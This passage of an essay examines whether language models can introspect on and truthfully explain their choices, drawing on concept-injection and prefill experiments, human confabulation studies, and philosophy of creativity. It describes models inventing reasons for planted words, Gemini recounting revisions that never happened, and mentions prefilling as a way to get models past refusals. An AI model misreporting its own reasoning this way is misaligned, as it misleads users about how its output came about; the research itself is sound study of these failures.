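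Even at the best settings, the model usually failed. When the injection was weak, it usually reported nothing. Sometimes it denied having an injected thought in words the thought had plainly influenced. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it wrote that it detected nothing and that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When the injection was too strong, the model wrote about the concept instead of answering. After a strong injection of "poetry", it ignored the question and began to write about poetry as a living breath. The model can therefore report a concept only within a narrow range of strengths, where the injection is strong enough to report but not so strong that it replaces the report.

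A model can also detect a thought without naming it correctly. Lindsey subtracted concept vectors instead of adding them, and at strength 4 the model detected the change about as often as it detected an ordinary injection. But the words it gave, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", followed no clear pattern. The model may have detected a disturbance and then made up what it was about.

The results also depend heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injecting a concept raised "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept itself. People asking a model about a poem don't use a prompt like this.

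Post-training also seems to matter. Lindsey scored models by subtracting the rate of false claims from the rate of correct detections, so a model could not raise its score by always claiming to detect something. No model with only pre-training scored above zero. Variants that developers had trained to refuse less sometimes made many false claims. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, performed best, but among the other models, capability did not predict performance well.

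*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that other researchers have since repeated the basic result on models with publicly available weights. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) reports signs of detection inside a model whose replies denied any injection. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) think such models may be detecting only that something is odd. Shiller (*LLM Introspection*, 2026) reran a year of these experiments on many models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection. He adds that only the leading companies can run the test on the models most likely to have the ability.

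Published results on models newer than Opus 4 and 4.1 come from somewhat different tests. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which includes a version of the injected-thought test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers wrote the opening of the model's reply, in which it claimed to detect a thought, so the model only had to name the thought. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant". When the researchers injected a concept while the model was reading the user's message, it named that concept in most trials. Injecting "lightning" had a strong effect only at the point where the model had to name the thought, and did not make it write the word earlier in the reply.

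The "most trials" result and the 20 per cent figure measure different things, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily show an improvement. The newer test seems to leave out the harder step of noticing that there is a thought to report. Lindsey finds it unsurprising that a model can name the concept once it has noticed something, since models under this kind of influence tend to talk about the concept anyway.

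### Telling a thought from a text

An injected concept might simply make the model hallucinate a word in the text, because Lindsey made the vectors from the model's activations while it read text. To test this, he showed the model an unrelated sentence in the second experiment and injected a concept at the sentence's token positions. He then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to report what word it was thinking about while reading it.

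A repetition counted only if it matched the sentence exactly. For the other question, a grading model picked which of ten words was closest to the answer, so guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. All nine models got both answers right for the same sentence and concept at rates well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 again did best.

The model could therefore retrieve either the injected concept or the sentence, depending on the question, probably by using different attention heads. Lindsey does not find this especially surprising, since models must select among internal mechanisms all the time. The result also depended on the wording of the prompt. In informal tests, the Opus models did much worse when the prompt no longer told them to answer immediately.

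### "Did you mean to say that?"

The third experiment comes closest to asking a poet about a word choice. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but he wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". This technique is called prefilling. In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Models usually called it an accident.

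A model could reach this answer in two ways. It could reread the sentence, work out what it would probably have said, and see that "bread" is unlikely. An outsider could do much the same. Or it could use what it had already computed before the reply, including its prediction of the next word. Lindsey calls these predictions the model's prior "intentions", in quotation marks, because the software draws the model's reply from them.

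To find out which, Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the model's activations at the positions of the sentence, before the prefilled word. The visible conversation stayed exactly the same. With the injection, Opus 4.1 was much more likely to accept "bread" as its own. Three comparisons help to explain why:

- Injecting some other random word did not have the same effect, so the injected concept had to match the prefilled word.
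- Injecting bread after the prefilled word, during the question about whether the model had meant it, did not have the same effect either. What mattered was the state of the model before it "spoke".
- Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure that the injection hadn't changed what it read there.

The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, though many other models showed it to some degree. It was strongest when the injection was made at a layer slightly over halfway through the network, and it disappeared at the layer that worked best in the first two experiments. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms rather than one general faculty of introspection. In this experiment, the mechanism might be an attention head that compares the word in the reply with the word that earlier activations predicted. Such a check would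 be useful because people often use prefilled text to get a model to do things it would otherwise refuse.

When the model accepted "bread" as intended, it also made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind. In one trial the explanation was so strained that the model backed away from it, and in another it was plausible enough that the model asserted it confidently. Whether the model said it had meant the word therefore depended on an internal state, but its explanation did not describe where that state had come from. If this carries over to verse, a model might be able to tell that a word in a stanza was not the one it was going to write, and still invent its reasons for the words it did write.

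The experiment doesn't establish exactly what information the model uses. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities between the raw text and a finished prediction. The injection might have given the model a false memory of planning to say "bread", or made the sentence seem more closely connected with bread, so that the word looked like a natural response. It is also unclear whether such a false memory would amount to an intention.

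*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) tests a more natural version on Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model. It uses states that the model produced while reading a different prompt, instead of injecting an artificial vector. The prompts come in pairs of the same length, one open and one specific, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The model answered one prompt and then had to report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer.

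When the model chose its own food, it correctly reported that there was no prefill. The researchers then replaced the information stored for the open prompt with the information stored for the haggis prompt. The model now reported a prefill, although they had not changed its answer. The swap produced this false report in all eight subjects they tried, including sports, inventions and philosophers, though its timing mattered in some.

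The swap could also make the model miss a prefill. When the researchers started the model's answer to the open prompt with "Haggis is", it detected the prefill. In the five subjects where short prefills reliably led to detection, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After the researchers swapped in the stored information from the matching specific prompt, that probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

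The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, just before the model began to assess it. The model therefore does not seem to record whether a text is its own while writing it, but makes the comparison when asked. This is good evidence of grounding, since the verdict changed with the stored state while the text stayed the same.

It is weaker evidence that the state was an intention. The information that G. and Lindsey replaced came from the user's request, so after the swap the model was in effect looking back at a request for haggis. Anyone who saw an essay on pizza after that request might suspect interference. The detections before any swap are harder to explain this way, because haggis is a good answer to "think of a food". To flag it, the model needed some sense that it would have chosen something else.

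Models also treat their own text differently without being asked about it. G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of the model's predictions,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is near 0 when one token is almost certain and rises as the probabilities spread out. For Llama-3.1-70B, the median was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text. Much of that gap could come from the difference between chat and web pages. But when five models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, each made more confident predictions on its own answers than on any other model's. In a separate comparison of model sizes, this advantage was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

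G. and Lindsey tested whether a model spots a prefill by noticing this loss of confidence. They divided the effect of the swap into two parts, one along the model's representations of entropy and surprise and one outside them. The part along those representations left the verdict unchanged, while the other part reproduced the whole effect. So a model can react to unfamiliar text through one mechanism and report on it through another. Something similar may happen in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an internal "BUT" that appeared when researchers prefilled the model to act against its own preferences, but such an internal objection need not lead to an accurate report.

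### Thinking of a word on request

In Nelson and Narens's terms, the first three experiments concern monitoring, and the fourth concerns control. In that experiment, Lindsey asked the model to write out a given sentence while either thinking or *not* thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He then compared the activations at each token with the concept vector for that word, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely the directions of two vectors match.

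All nine models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, and most still represented it somewhat even then. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction. The effect was much weaker or absent when the prompt only contained a positive or negative remark, such as "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums". This makes it less likely that the models were reacting only to the tone of the surrounding sentence.

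In older models, the word was still present at the last layer, where it could affect what the model wrote next. In Opus 4.1 it had faded by then, so the model could hold the word in its activations without becoming more likely to write it. But Lindsey notes that this ability may not require introspection, because attention could carry a word from the instructions to later positions without the model registering that it is thinking about anything.

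The July 2026 research found more elaborate examples, using a method that lists the words an internal state would, on average, make the model more likely to write. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" topped the list across a range of layers, and words such as "thinking" and "imagery" also appeared. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

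The target concept almost never appeared without an instruction. When models were told to think about it, it appeared in a substantial share of trials, and more often in larger models. Telling them to ignore it made it appear less often but did not eliminate it, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. When the model failed to suppress a thought, the word "damn" sometimes appeared on the list. But some of this may be priming rather than control, since mentioning a concept could bring it up almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it.

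## How human artists and earlier art programs account for their choices

When Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the planted word "bread" as its own, it made up a reason for having thought of it. People do something very similar, and a common defence of machine creativity, the parity argument, starts from that fact:

1. People often explain their choices with reasons that played no part in them.
2. Many of these people are creative all the same.
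3. So a machine's failure to explain its choices cannot by itself show that the machine isn't creative.

The argument removes one objection to calling a machine creative, but it gives no positive reason to do so and doesn't make the machine's explanations any more accurate. It also groups artists who admit they don't know where a line came from with artists who confidently give a false account, and these are rather different failures.

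### Poets who cannot explain their poems

In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates asks some poets to explain their own most polished passages and finds that almost any bystander could explain them better. He concludes that poets write through a natural gift and inspiration, like prophets who say fine things without understanding them. In *Ion*, he compares inspiration to a magnet holding a chain of iron rings, in which a god moves the poet, the poet moves the performer, and the performer moves the audience. His example of an inspired poet is Tynnichus of Chalcis, who wrote one hymn that everybody sang and nothing else worth remembering.

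Plato is less useful to the parity argument than he first seems, because his Socrates credits the god with the hymn. A poet who can't explain a poem therefore also loses the credit for it. By the same reasoning, the credit for a chatbot's poem might go to its developers or to the people whose writing it learned from.

Kant drew nearly the opposite conclusion in section 46 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), where he defines genius as the inborn talent through which nature gives the rule to art. He says people with this talent don't know how their ideas came to them, can't have such ideas at will and can't give others instructions for producing similar work. He treats this ignorance as part of originality, since other people could follow any rule the artist could state. The parity argument depends on a view like this, although Kant reserved art for beings who act on reasons.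 Whether creativity requires intention is a separate dispute.

Many later artists and scientists have described their work much as Kant would expect. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) cite a collection of such accounts, in which creative people seem almost like bystanders to their own thinking. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that an important idea came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, though nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to lead up to it. Henry James wrote of dropping an idea into "the deep well of unconscious cerebration", hoping it would come up improved.

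Nisbett and Wilson admit that this evidence is anecdotal. It is also somewhat circular, because people who report seeing none of the process are relying on introspection to say so.

### Reasons that people make up

Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments concern the other failure, in which people readily give wrong reasons. In the experiment closest to a poet's choice of word, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Across eight such tests, learning the related pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer ("Tide" for the detergent), from 10 to 20 per cent on average. When the researchers asked why they had given an answer, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent,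 or that their mothers used it.

People also credit things that had no effect on them. In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86 per cent of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. A writer deciding whether to keep such a passage could easily make the same mistake.

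Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause them, using theories they share with everyone around them. If so, an outsider should give the same explanations. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a job applicant's file and rate her. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The women then said how much each detail had influenced their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how much such details would influence someone. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

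| Rating of the applicant | Women's reports and the true effects | Women's reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women were very accurate about what had influenced their judgments of intelligence and very inaccurate about their other judgments. But in every case, their reports closely matched those of observers who had only a general description of the situation and no judgments of their own to introspect on. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that an accurate report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than such an observer's. Critics later disputed the statistics and argued that the same data do show some introspective access.

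Nisbett and Wilson's experiments show that people can be badly wrong about causes without noticing. But because they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, the experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary life, let alone among artists. In their stocking study, the four pairs were identical, and shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the influence of position because admitting it would have sounded silly.

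Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, could catch individual people making up reasons because they switched what each person had chosen. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

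People noticed 46 of the 354 switches at the time, or 13 per cent. They noticed no more than 27 per cent even when they had unlimited time to choose and the faces were less similar. Including people who claimed afterwards to have noticed something, the overall figure was at most 26 per cent. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

Independent raters found the explanations of switched choices as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real ones. Some people cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that still fitted their original choice. For example, someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. The true reason, or at least a trace of the original choice, sometimes appeared in the explanation even when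 the person hadn't noticed the switch.

The effect also occurs with taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had people choose a favourite jam or tea, secretly switched it, then asked them to taste or smell it again and explain their choice. People noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

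Lindsey's experiment with the planted word was close to a choice blindness test for models, except that "bread" was an odd answer, whereas either face was a reasonable choice. The haggis test on Llama is a better match because the planted answer suited the prompt, and Llama still detected it. Llama may do better than people on this narrow task, but the researchers asked it directly about interference, while nobody warned the people looking at photographs.

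Quickly choosing between two strangers' faces is also very different from working on a line of poetry for weeks. Johansson and colleagues accept that people can form very specific intentions, but warn against assuming that people do so every time they choose something.

### What people can report

The main reply to the parity argument is that it treats very different kinds of self-report as the same. People may be poor at saying what caused a choice but good at saying what they were trying to do, what they considered and what they rejected. Nisbett and Wilson largely agree, accepting that people know what they are attending to and know more than observers do about their own plans. Knowing her own intentions can therefore make a person better than an observer at explaining what she did.

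Nisbett and Wilson also accept that people can describe intermediate results. In an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most people soon tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint, even after persistent questioning. One of them, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson see no reason to doubt that he had this image or that it might have helped him, but they deny that it was the process that solved the problem.

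A poet's drafts are intermediate results too. A poet can truthfully say "I tried 'grand' and crossed it out" without knowing why "grand" came to mind. Think-aloud studies use this kind of knowledge by having people say what is going through their minds as they work. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped as people forget what was in front of them when they chose, so it helps to collect reports during the work.

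How well people can follow their own progress seems to depend on the kind of problem. Metcalfe and Wiebe, in *Intuition in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (1987), had people rate every 15 seconds how close they felt to a solution. The ratings climbed steadily on algebra problems, but on insight problems, where the answer tends to come all at once, they stayed fairly flat until just before the solution. If finding a good image is like solving an insight problem, a poet may be able to monitor slow revision much better than the arrival of the image.

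Research on creative metacognition studies this kind of monitoring and the knowledge behind it. Kaufman and Beghetto, in *In Praise of Clark Kent* (2013), use the term for knowing one's own creative strengths and limits and knowing when creativity is called for. Lebuda and Benedek, in *A Systematic Framework of Creative Metacognition* (2023), treat such knowledge as one component, alongside monitoring and control. A poet may know that she overuses adjectives and cut one from a draft without knowing what made her think of that adjective. Researchers can test monitoring by comparing people's ratings of their own ideas with independent judges' ratings, which partly makes up for the lack of a correct answer in art.

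### One poet's account of one poem

In *Human versus artificial creativity*, Holyoak (2025), a psychologist and poet, gives an unusually full account of how he wrote one of his poems. He relied partly on notes he made as soon as he had finished it.

Holyoak's poem "The Sifter" took him three and a half months. It began on 14 May 2025, when he watched a dying prince in the television series *The Leopard* talk of searching the ashes of his mistakes for specks of happiness. Two months earlier, Holyoak's house had burned down, and he had watched people in protective suits sift through the ruins of the neighbourhood. Within minutes of hearing the prince's words, he had a title, a theme (memory breaking into fragments in old age) and the opening words, "Here at the end".

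Then he got stuck. He lists what he tried and what was wrong with it:

- He collected words for the roles a person plays in life, including "dreamer", "schemer", "weaver" and "drifter", and found the set repetitive.
- He rejected "drifter" as a rhyme for "sifter" because it was forced and too obvious, and eventually used "laughter".
- He began with "I" and later brought in "you", to create some distance.
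- He wanted to include scattered memories but couldn't see how they could believably fall into strict rhyme and metre.

He was stuck on the last problem until July, when he watched sea grass swaying underwater in Sweden. Over the next few weeks, the sea grass reminded him of classical Chinese poetry, some of which he had translated, and he decided to alternate formal stanzas with short, bare fragments. He finished the poem in a few days. He found "flake" in a rhyming dictionary, and it led him to the image of last year's first snowflake.

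Unlike Gemini's account of its elephant poem, Holyoak's account mostly describes things that aren't in his poem. Some of them, such as the fire and the trip to Sweden, have outside support, but the only evidence for the rejected rhyme is his word and his notes.

Holyoak is more careful about causes. He writes that the sea grass "probably" suggested Chinese poetry because it was a glimpse of nature. He also noticed only afterwards that a poem he had planned to express resignation ends hopefully, which he attributes to his deep-seated optimism. He may be right, but here he is interpreting his poem much as a critic would.

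Holyoak then gave the poem, which had never been online, to GPT-5 and asked for an interpretation. GPT-5 wrote about the contrast between the two styles, the change from builder to sifter and the sense of renewal at the end, and Holyoak found nothing to dispute. An outsider with only the text could therefore match the poet on what the poem means, but could not have learned about "drifter" or the rhyming dictionary.

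Holyoak also asked GPT-5 to write an 18-line poem from the prince's words. It began to answer within about 15 seconds and produced rhymed couplets about ashes and golden specks. Two experienced poets read both poems without knowing who wrote which, and both correctly identified GPT-5's. One called it "pretty unoriginal and bland". The test used only one pair of poems, and Holyoak wrote one of them and chose the readers. The study also doesn't include an account by GPT-5 of how it wrote its poem, so readers can't use it to compare how Holyoak and GPT-5 explain their own work.

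Holyoak argues more broadly that a work of art is like a footprint. A mark that looks like a footprint is fake if no foot made it, and he thinks AI art will always be fake in this sense because no emotion or experience lies behind it. His conclusion about AI depends on a view about consciousness, but people can agree that a work's origin matters without agreeing on which origins make it genuine.

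### Programs that describe their own work

Researchers in computational creativity, the field that builds software meant to be creative, were working on machine explanations well before chatbots. In *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, Colton (2008) argues that people judge a work partly by how it was made. He imagines two almost identical paintings of dots. One artist says that each dot represents a friend, with the colour showing his feelings and the position showing how close they are. The other says he placed the dots at random. Colton thinks it perfectly reasonable to want only the first painting.

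In his view, people assume that programs can't be creative, so they think less of the work, and their low opinion then seems to confirm the assumption. To break this circle, he suggests describing a program's behaviour in terms of a tripod of skill, appreciation and imagination. A painter without skill would produce nothing, one without appreciation would produce nothing of value, and one without imagination would produce only pastiche.

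Colton rules out AARON, a painting program by the artist Harold Cohen, on this test because it could not judge its own pictures. Cohen went through them each morning and decided which to keep. Colton's own program, the Painting Fool, could paint portraits in a style that suited the sitter's expression, but he admits that in 2008 it did not yet show all three qualities at once. The tripod tests how a program's behaviour comes across to people, and Colton is open about trying to manage that impression. For example, the Painting Fool's website was written as if the program were speaking.

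The field calls this kind of commentary framing. *Framing In Computational Creativity* (Cook, Colton and colleagues, 2019), the first survey of the subject, describes it as a narrative context for the software's actions and motivations. *On the Notion of Framing in Computational Creativity* (Charnley, Pease and Colton, 2012) divides it into three questions to the maker: why did you do it, what did you mean by it, and how did you do it?

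Charnley and colleagues do not require a program's answers about its work to be true. Their starting point is Michael Craig-Martin's *An Oak Tree* (1973), a glass of water on a shelf with a text in which the artist insists that he has turned the water into an oak. Without the text, there is very little to the work. Human artists also forget things, keep them vague or make them up for effect, and Charnley and colleagues see no reason to hold software to a stricter rule. They propose running the art program alongside a story generator that might even invent a religious belief for the software. By this standard, Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud would be acceptable framing. But someone who asks a chatbot why it wrote a line usually wants the real reason, and cannot tell that the answer is part of the artwork.

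Charnley and colleagues also point out that software, unlike people, can keep a complete record of its key decisions. A program that evolves pictures over many generations could show the ancestors of the finished picture. Commentary that draws on such a record can be true as well as interesting.

The Painting Fool did this at an exhibition in Paris in 2013, which Colton, Cook and colleagues, in *On Acid Drops and Teardrops*, describe in detail. The program painted portraits of about 100 visitors, as follows:

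1. It read articles from the *Guardian* all day, using key phrases from each one to find the next.
2. It scored each article as positive or negative and averaged the last ten scores, which put it in one of six "moods".
3. It told the sitter its mood and asked for a matching expression, such as a sad one.
4. It chose an adjective to suit the mood, such as "bleary", and used it to select a background, an image filter and a painting style.
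5. It painted the portrait, used a separate vision system to check whether the result fitted the adjective, and printed a commentary for the sitter.

In its most negative mood, which came up in roughly one attempt in six, the painting program refused to paint and sent the visitor away, quoting a depressing phrase from an article. It added that it had used no random numbers to decide. The developers avoided them because nobody can say anything interesting about why a particular random number came up. They call the program "accountably unpredictable" because they could not predict its mood, but it could always report what it had been reading.

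The Painting Fool's "mood" is partly fictional, because the program had an average score and there is no reason to think it felt anything. But its explanation did depend on the state it described, since different articles would have produced a different average, portrait and commentary. The program deserves little credit for the explanation's accuracy, because its developers had decided in advance which number the commentary would include and what to call it. Nobody has labelled the activations in a language model or connected them to its explanation.

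*Let's FACE it. Finnish Poetry Generation with Aesthetics and Framing* (Hämäläinen and Alnajjar, 2019) describes a program that writes Finnish poems and comments on them. The program starts from an existing poem, makes 100 variants and changes them over 50 generations, each time keeping the variants that score best on sound, meaning, imagery and metaphor. It writes its commentary by filling in a template based on the same scores. For a poem that this program selected, "I valued the rhyme" would be roughly true, because the program used the rhyme score to select it.

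Hämäläinen and Alnajjar then trained a neural network to write verse, using the program's poems as examples. The scores shaped those examples, but the network doesn't use them to choose words. The same template could describe the network's poem just as accurately, but the description would no longer explain how the poem was chosen.

### Whether commentary makes software seem more creative

There is little direct evidence that framing changes how people see the software, although it is supposed to. *How Does Embodiment Affect the Human Perception of Computational Creativity?* (2022) lists framing among factors that researchers have "identified or hypothesised". Colton had only anecdotal evidence that people valued the Painting Fool's pictures more when they could watch it paint. The Paris exhibition was a cultural event and included no experiment, though many sitters were very surprised by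 their portraits.

Colton and colleagues also entered two games by ANGELINA, a program that designs video games, in a game-making contest in December 2013. For one game, they explained at length that software had made it and included the program's commentary. For the other, they edited the commentary to hide this. Among 780 entries, the openly machine-made game came 180th for mood and 282nd for innovation, while the disguised one came 479th and 525th. Colton and colleagues saw nothing especially innovative in the first game and suspect that reviewers were rewarding the research project. But the games differed, only 26 people rated the disguised one, and it did better on humour. Both also had a commentary, so the comparison is better evidence about disclosure than about framing.

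Pennanen, Linkola and colleagues (2025), in *From Product to Producer*, ran a better-controlled test of a related idea, with 30 people in one experiment and 60 in another. Participants rated drawings after seeing only the finished picture, then after also seeing a video of the lines appearing, and then after also seeing the robot at work. According to Aalto University's *Is AI truly creative?*, participants judged the drawings more creative the more they saw.

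Neuroscience News' *Seeing Is Believing* explains that participants were told AI was driving the robots, but the researchers had programmed them to copy drawings by a human artist. Seeing the drawing process raised people's ratings even though the robots had made no artistic choices. A written explanation might well have the same effect, in which case an audience's impression of creativity would be poor evidence that the explanation is true.

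### A fair standard for people and machines

It would be unfair to require a full causal account of every choice, because people can't give one even for why they named a particular detergent. But accepting any account that fits the finished work would be much too lenient, since a critic who never saw the work being made could write one.

It is more reasonable to expect makers to report what they are in a position to know, such as their aim, the options that came up, the ones they rejected and when the plan changed. The account should depend on what happened, so if the same poem had come about in a different way, the account would be different. It should also include more than a well-informed outsider could work out from the poem, which is Nisbett and Wilson's test for awareness. "I don't know where that came from" should count as a good answer when it is true.

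By this standard, Holyoak's account of his poem's history is good, but his explanation of its hopeful ending is weaker. The Painting Fool's account is good for the few decisions it records. Gemini's is poor because it describes revisions that never took place.

Explanations from artists, older art programs and language models should all meet the same standard, but the ways of checking them differ. Researchers may be able to check a poet's explanation against notebooks and witnesses, and an older art program's against a log. With a language model, they can change an internal state and see whether the explanation changes too, which they can't do nearly as precisely with a poet.

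Failing the standard counts against the explanation but not necessarily against the work. Poincaré couldn't say how his idea came to him on the omnibus, but it was still his idea, and the parity argument is right about that. Meeting the standard doesn't settle the matter in the machine's favour either. The Painting Fool could give a true reason for turning a visitor away, but few people would conclude from this alone that it had wanted to turn the visitor away.

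## Whether creativity requires intention

Many philosophers think that something with no desires or aims can't be creative, however good its work is. For them, it matters a great deal whether the Painting Fool wanted to turn its visitor away. Their opponents think that something without desires or aims can be creative. If they are right, a chatbot could be a creative poet even if it made up every reason it gave for its poems.

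### New, valuable and surprising

Psychologists mostly use the "standard definition", under which a product is creative if it is novel and valuable. Novelty isn't enough because, as Kant observed, nonsense can be original. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, think psychologists favour this definition partly because it suits experiments. If the task is to solve a puzzle, a researcher can easily check whether an answer works and whether the person has given it before.

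The philosopher Margaret Boden adds that a creative idea must be surprising. She also distinguishes ideas that are new to the world from ideas new only to the person who has them, so a child who rhymes "moon" with "spoon" for the first time may be creative in the second sense. An idea can surprise people by combining familiar things, by exploring what existing rules allow, or by changing the rules. A sonnet about cheese combines familiar things. The first poet to give up rhyme in a tradition that had always required it changed the rules.

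The standard definition leaves out how the work came about. Paul and Stokes think a creative product must also be made in the right way, but theorists disagree about which way that is. Some require a process with no clear path to a solution, some require blind variation, and some rule out copying. Maria Kronfeldner requires spontaneity, meaning some independence from the maker's intentions and existing knowledge. Paul and Stokes prefer agency. The two criteria seem to conflict, though a poet could aim at a good poem without controlling how each line arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether a creative process must express the creator's agency.

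In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) name and reject the intentional agency condition, which says that creativity requires intentional agency. They define intentional agency as acting on goals that one *consciously* represents and desires. Because this definition requires consciousness, anyone who accepts the condition and thinks models aren't conscious can rule out creative AI without further argument. Paul and Stokes would accept a version that doesn't mention consciousness, requiring only that the work be the non-accidental result of agency.

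*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) counts intentionality and deeper understanding among the "hard problems" of AI creativity. According to the paper, agents built on language models make creative products, though not at the most sophisticated level, but the processes behind those products still lack key aspects of creativity.

### The case for requiring intention

Berys Gaut is the condition's best-known defender. He imagines someone who accidentally knocks over a set of paints in a studio. The paint spills onto a canvas and happens to form a beautiful, original painting. The painting is new and valuable, but Gaut thinks the person was lucky rather than creative. He also describes a tree that grows an elegant and distinctive canopy. The tree isn't creative either, because it has no beliefs or desires and so isn't acting.

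The tree is the closer comparison for AI, since a model that writes a sonnet on request doesn't do so by accident. Brainard makes a similar point in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* about houseplants, which don't grow towards a window by accident but don't do it intentionally either. So even if a model's good work is no accident, the model may not have meant to produce it.

Paul and Stokes argue from how people talk about art. If someone calls Jackson Pollock's *White Light* creative and is asked why, the answer will probably mention how Pollock dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor. They also think that calling a sunset creative would be nonsense. The Pollock example supports the view that process matters, but not necessarily that agency does. Paul and Stokes accept that some of their arguments may equally support other requirements on the process, and that none is conclusive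 on its own.

Their argument from praise is more specific:

1. To call someone creative is to praise them.
2. People deserve praise only for things they are responsible for.
3. Being responsible, in this sense, requires doing the thing intentionally.
4. So only something that acts intentionally can be creative.

In IAI's *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, Stokes and Paul argue that snowflakes and sand dunes are new and beautiful, but the water and wind that form them deserve no praise because they aren't agents. They think it is unclear whether art programs are agents.

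Brainard asks what kind of responsibility the argument needs. On Gary Watson's account, an action is attributable to someone if it discloses what they stand for. When Brainard asked ChatGPT for a sonnet about cheese, it wrote a fairly funny one praising cheddar and brie, but she thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that it has a sense of humour or appreciates cheese. Susan Wolf's account is stricter, because it also requires makers to see in their work what other people see in it. Suppose astigmatism had prevented El Greco from noticing that the figures in his portraits were elongated. He would still have painted them intentionally, but Wolf thinks it would be a mistake to judge him by what others see in them.

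Watson's test is hard to apply to commissioned work. A poet who hates cheese could write the same sonnet for a cheesemaker, and it would reveal her skill and wit but not her tastes. Brainard would have to show that the sonnet doesn't reveal any skill or wit in ChatGPT.

Brainard adds a condition of her own, curiosity. She compares two carpenters who each build a beautiful dollhouse. One follows the plans in a library book, while the other starts with a vague idea and works out the rest as she goes. Brainard considers only the second creative. This fits Gaut's view that creative people can't know in advance both their exact goal and exactly how to achieve it. Brainard infers that being creative always involves gaining knowledge, understanding or something similar, and argues that creative people must be motivated to gain it. A model may learn things, but it doesn't matter to the model whether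 it does.

Her carpenters differ in more than one way, though, because the one with the book is also uninterested in the work. Suppose another carpenter cares only about getting paid, and improvises only because someone has borrowed the book. If this carpenter's dollhouse is as original as the curious carpenter's, it seems odd to deny that she was creative.

Brainard's evidence that ChatGPT isn't curious includes its statement that it has no preferences. Langland-Hassan, who is on the other side of the dispute, quotes a statement by Microsoft's Bing chatbot that it has an aim, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*. Developers shape such statements in post-training, so neither is strong evidence. The fact that ChatGPT pursued nothing until someone gave it a task is better evidence that it isn't curious. Brainard was writing about the models of mid-2023. Newer agents choose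 many of their own subgoals, but a person usually still sets the overall task.

### Which arguments need self-knowledge

According to most of these arguments, creativity requires goals but not self-knowledge. A dog digging for a bone has a goal even if it knows nothing about its own mind, and Brainard accepts that animals can be curious.

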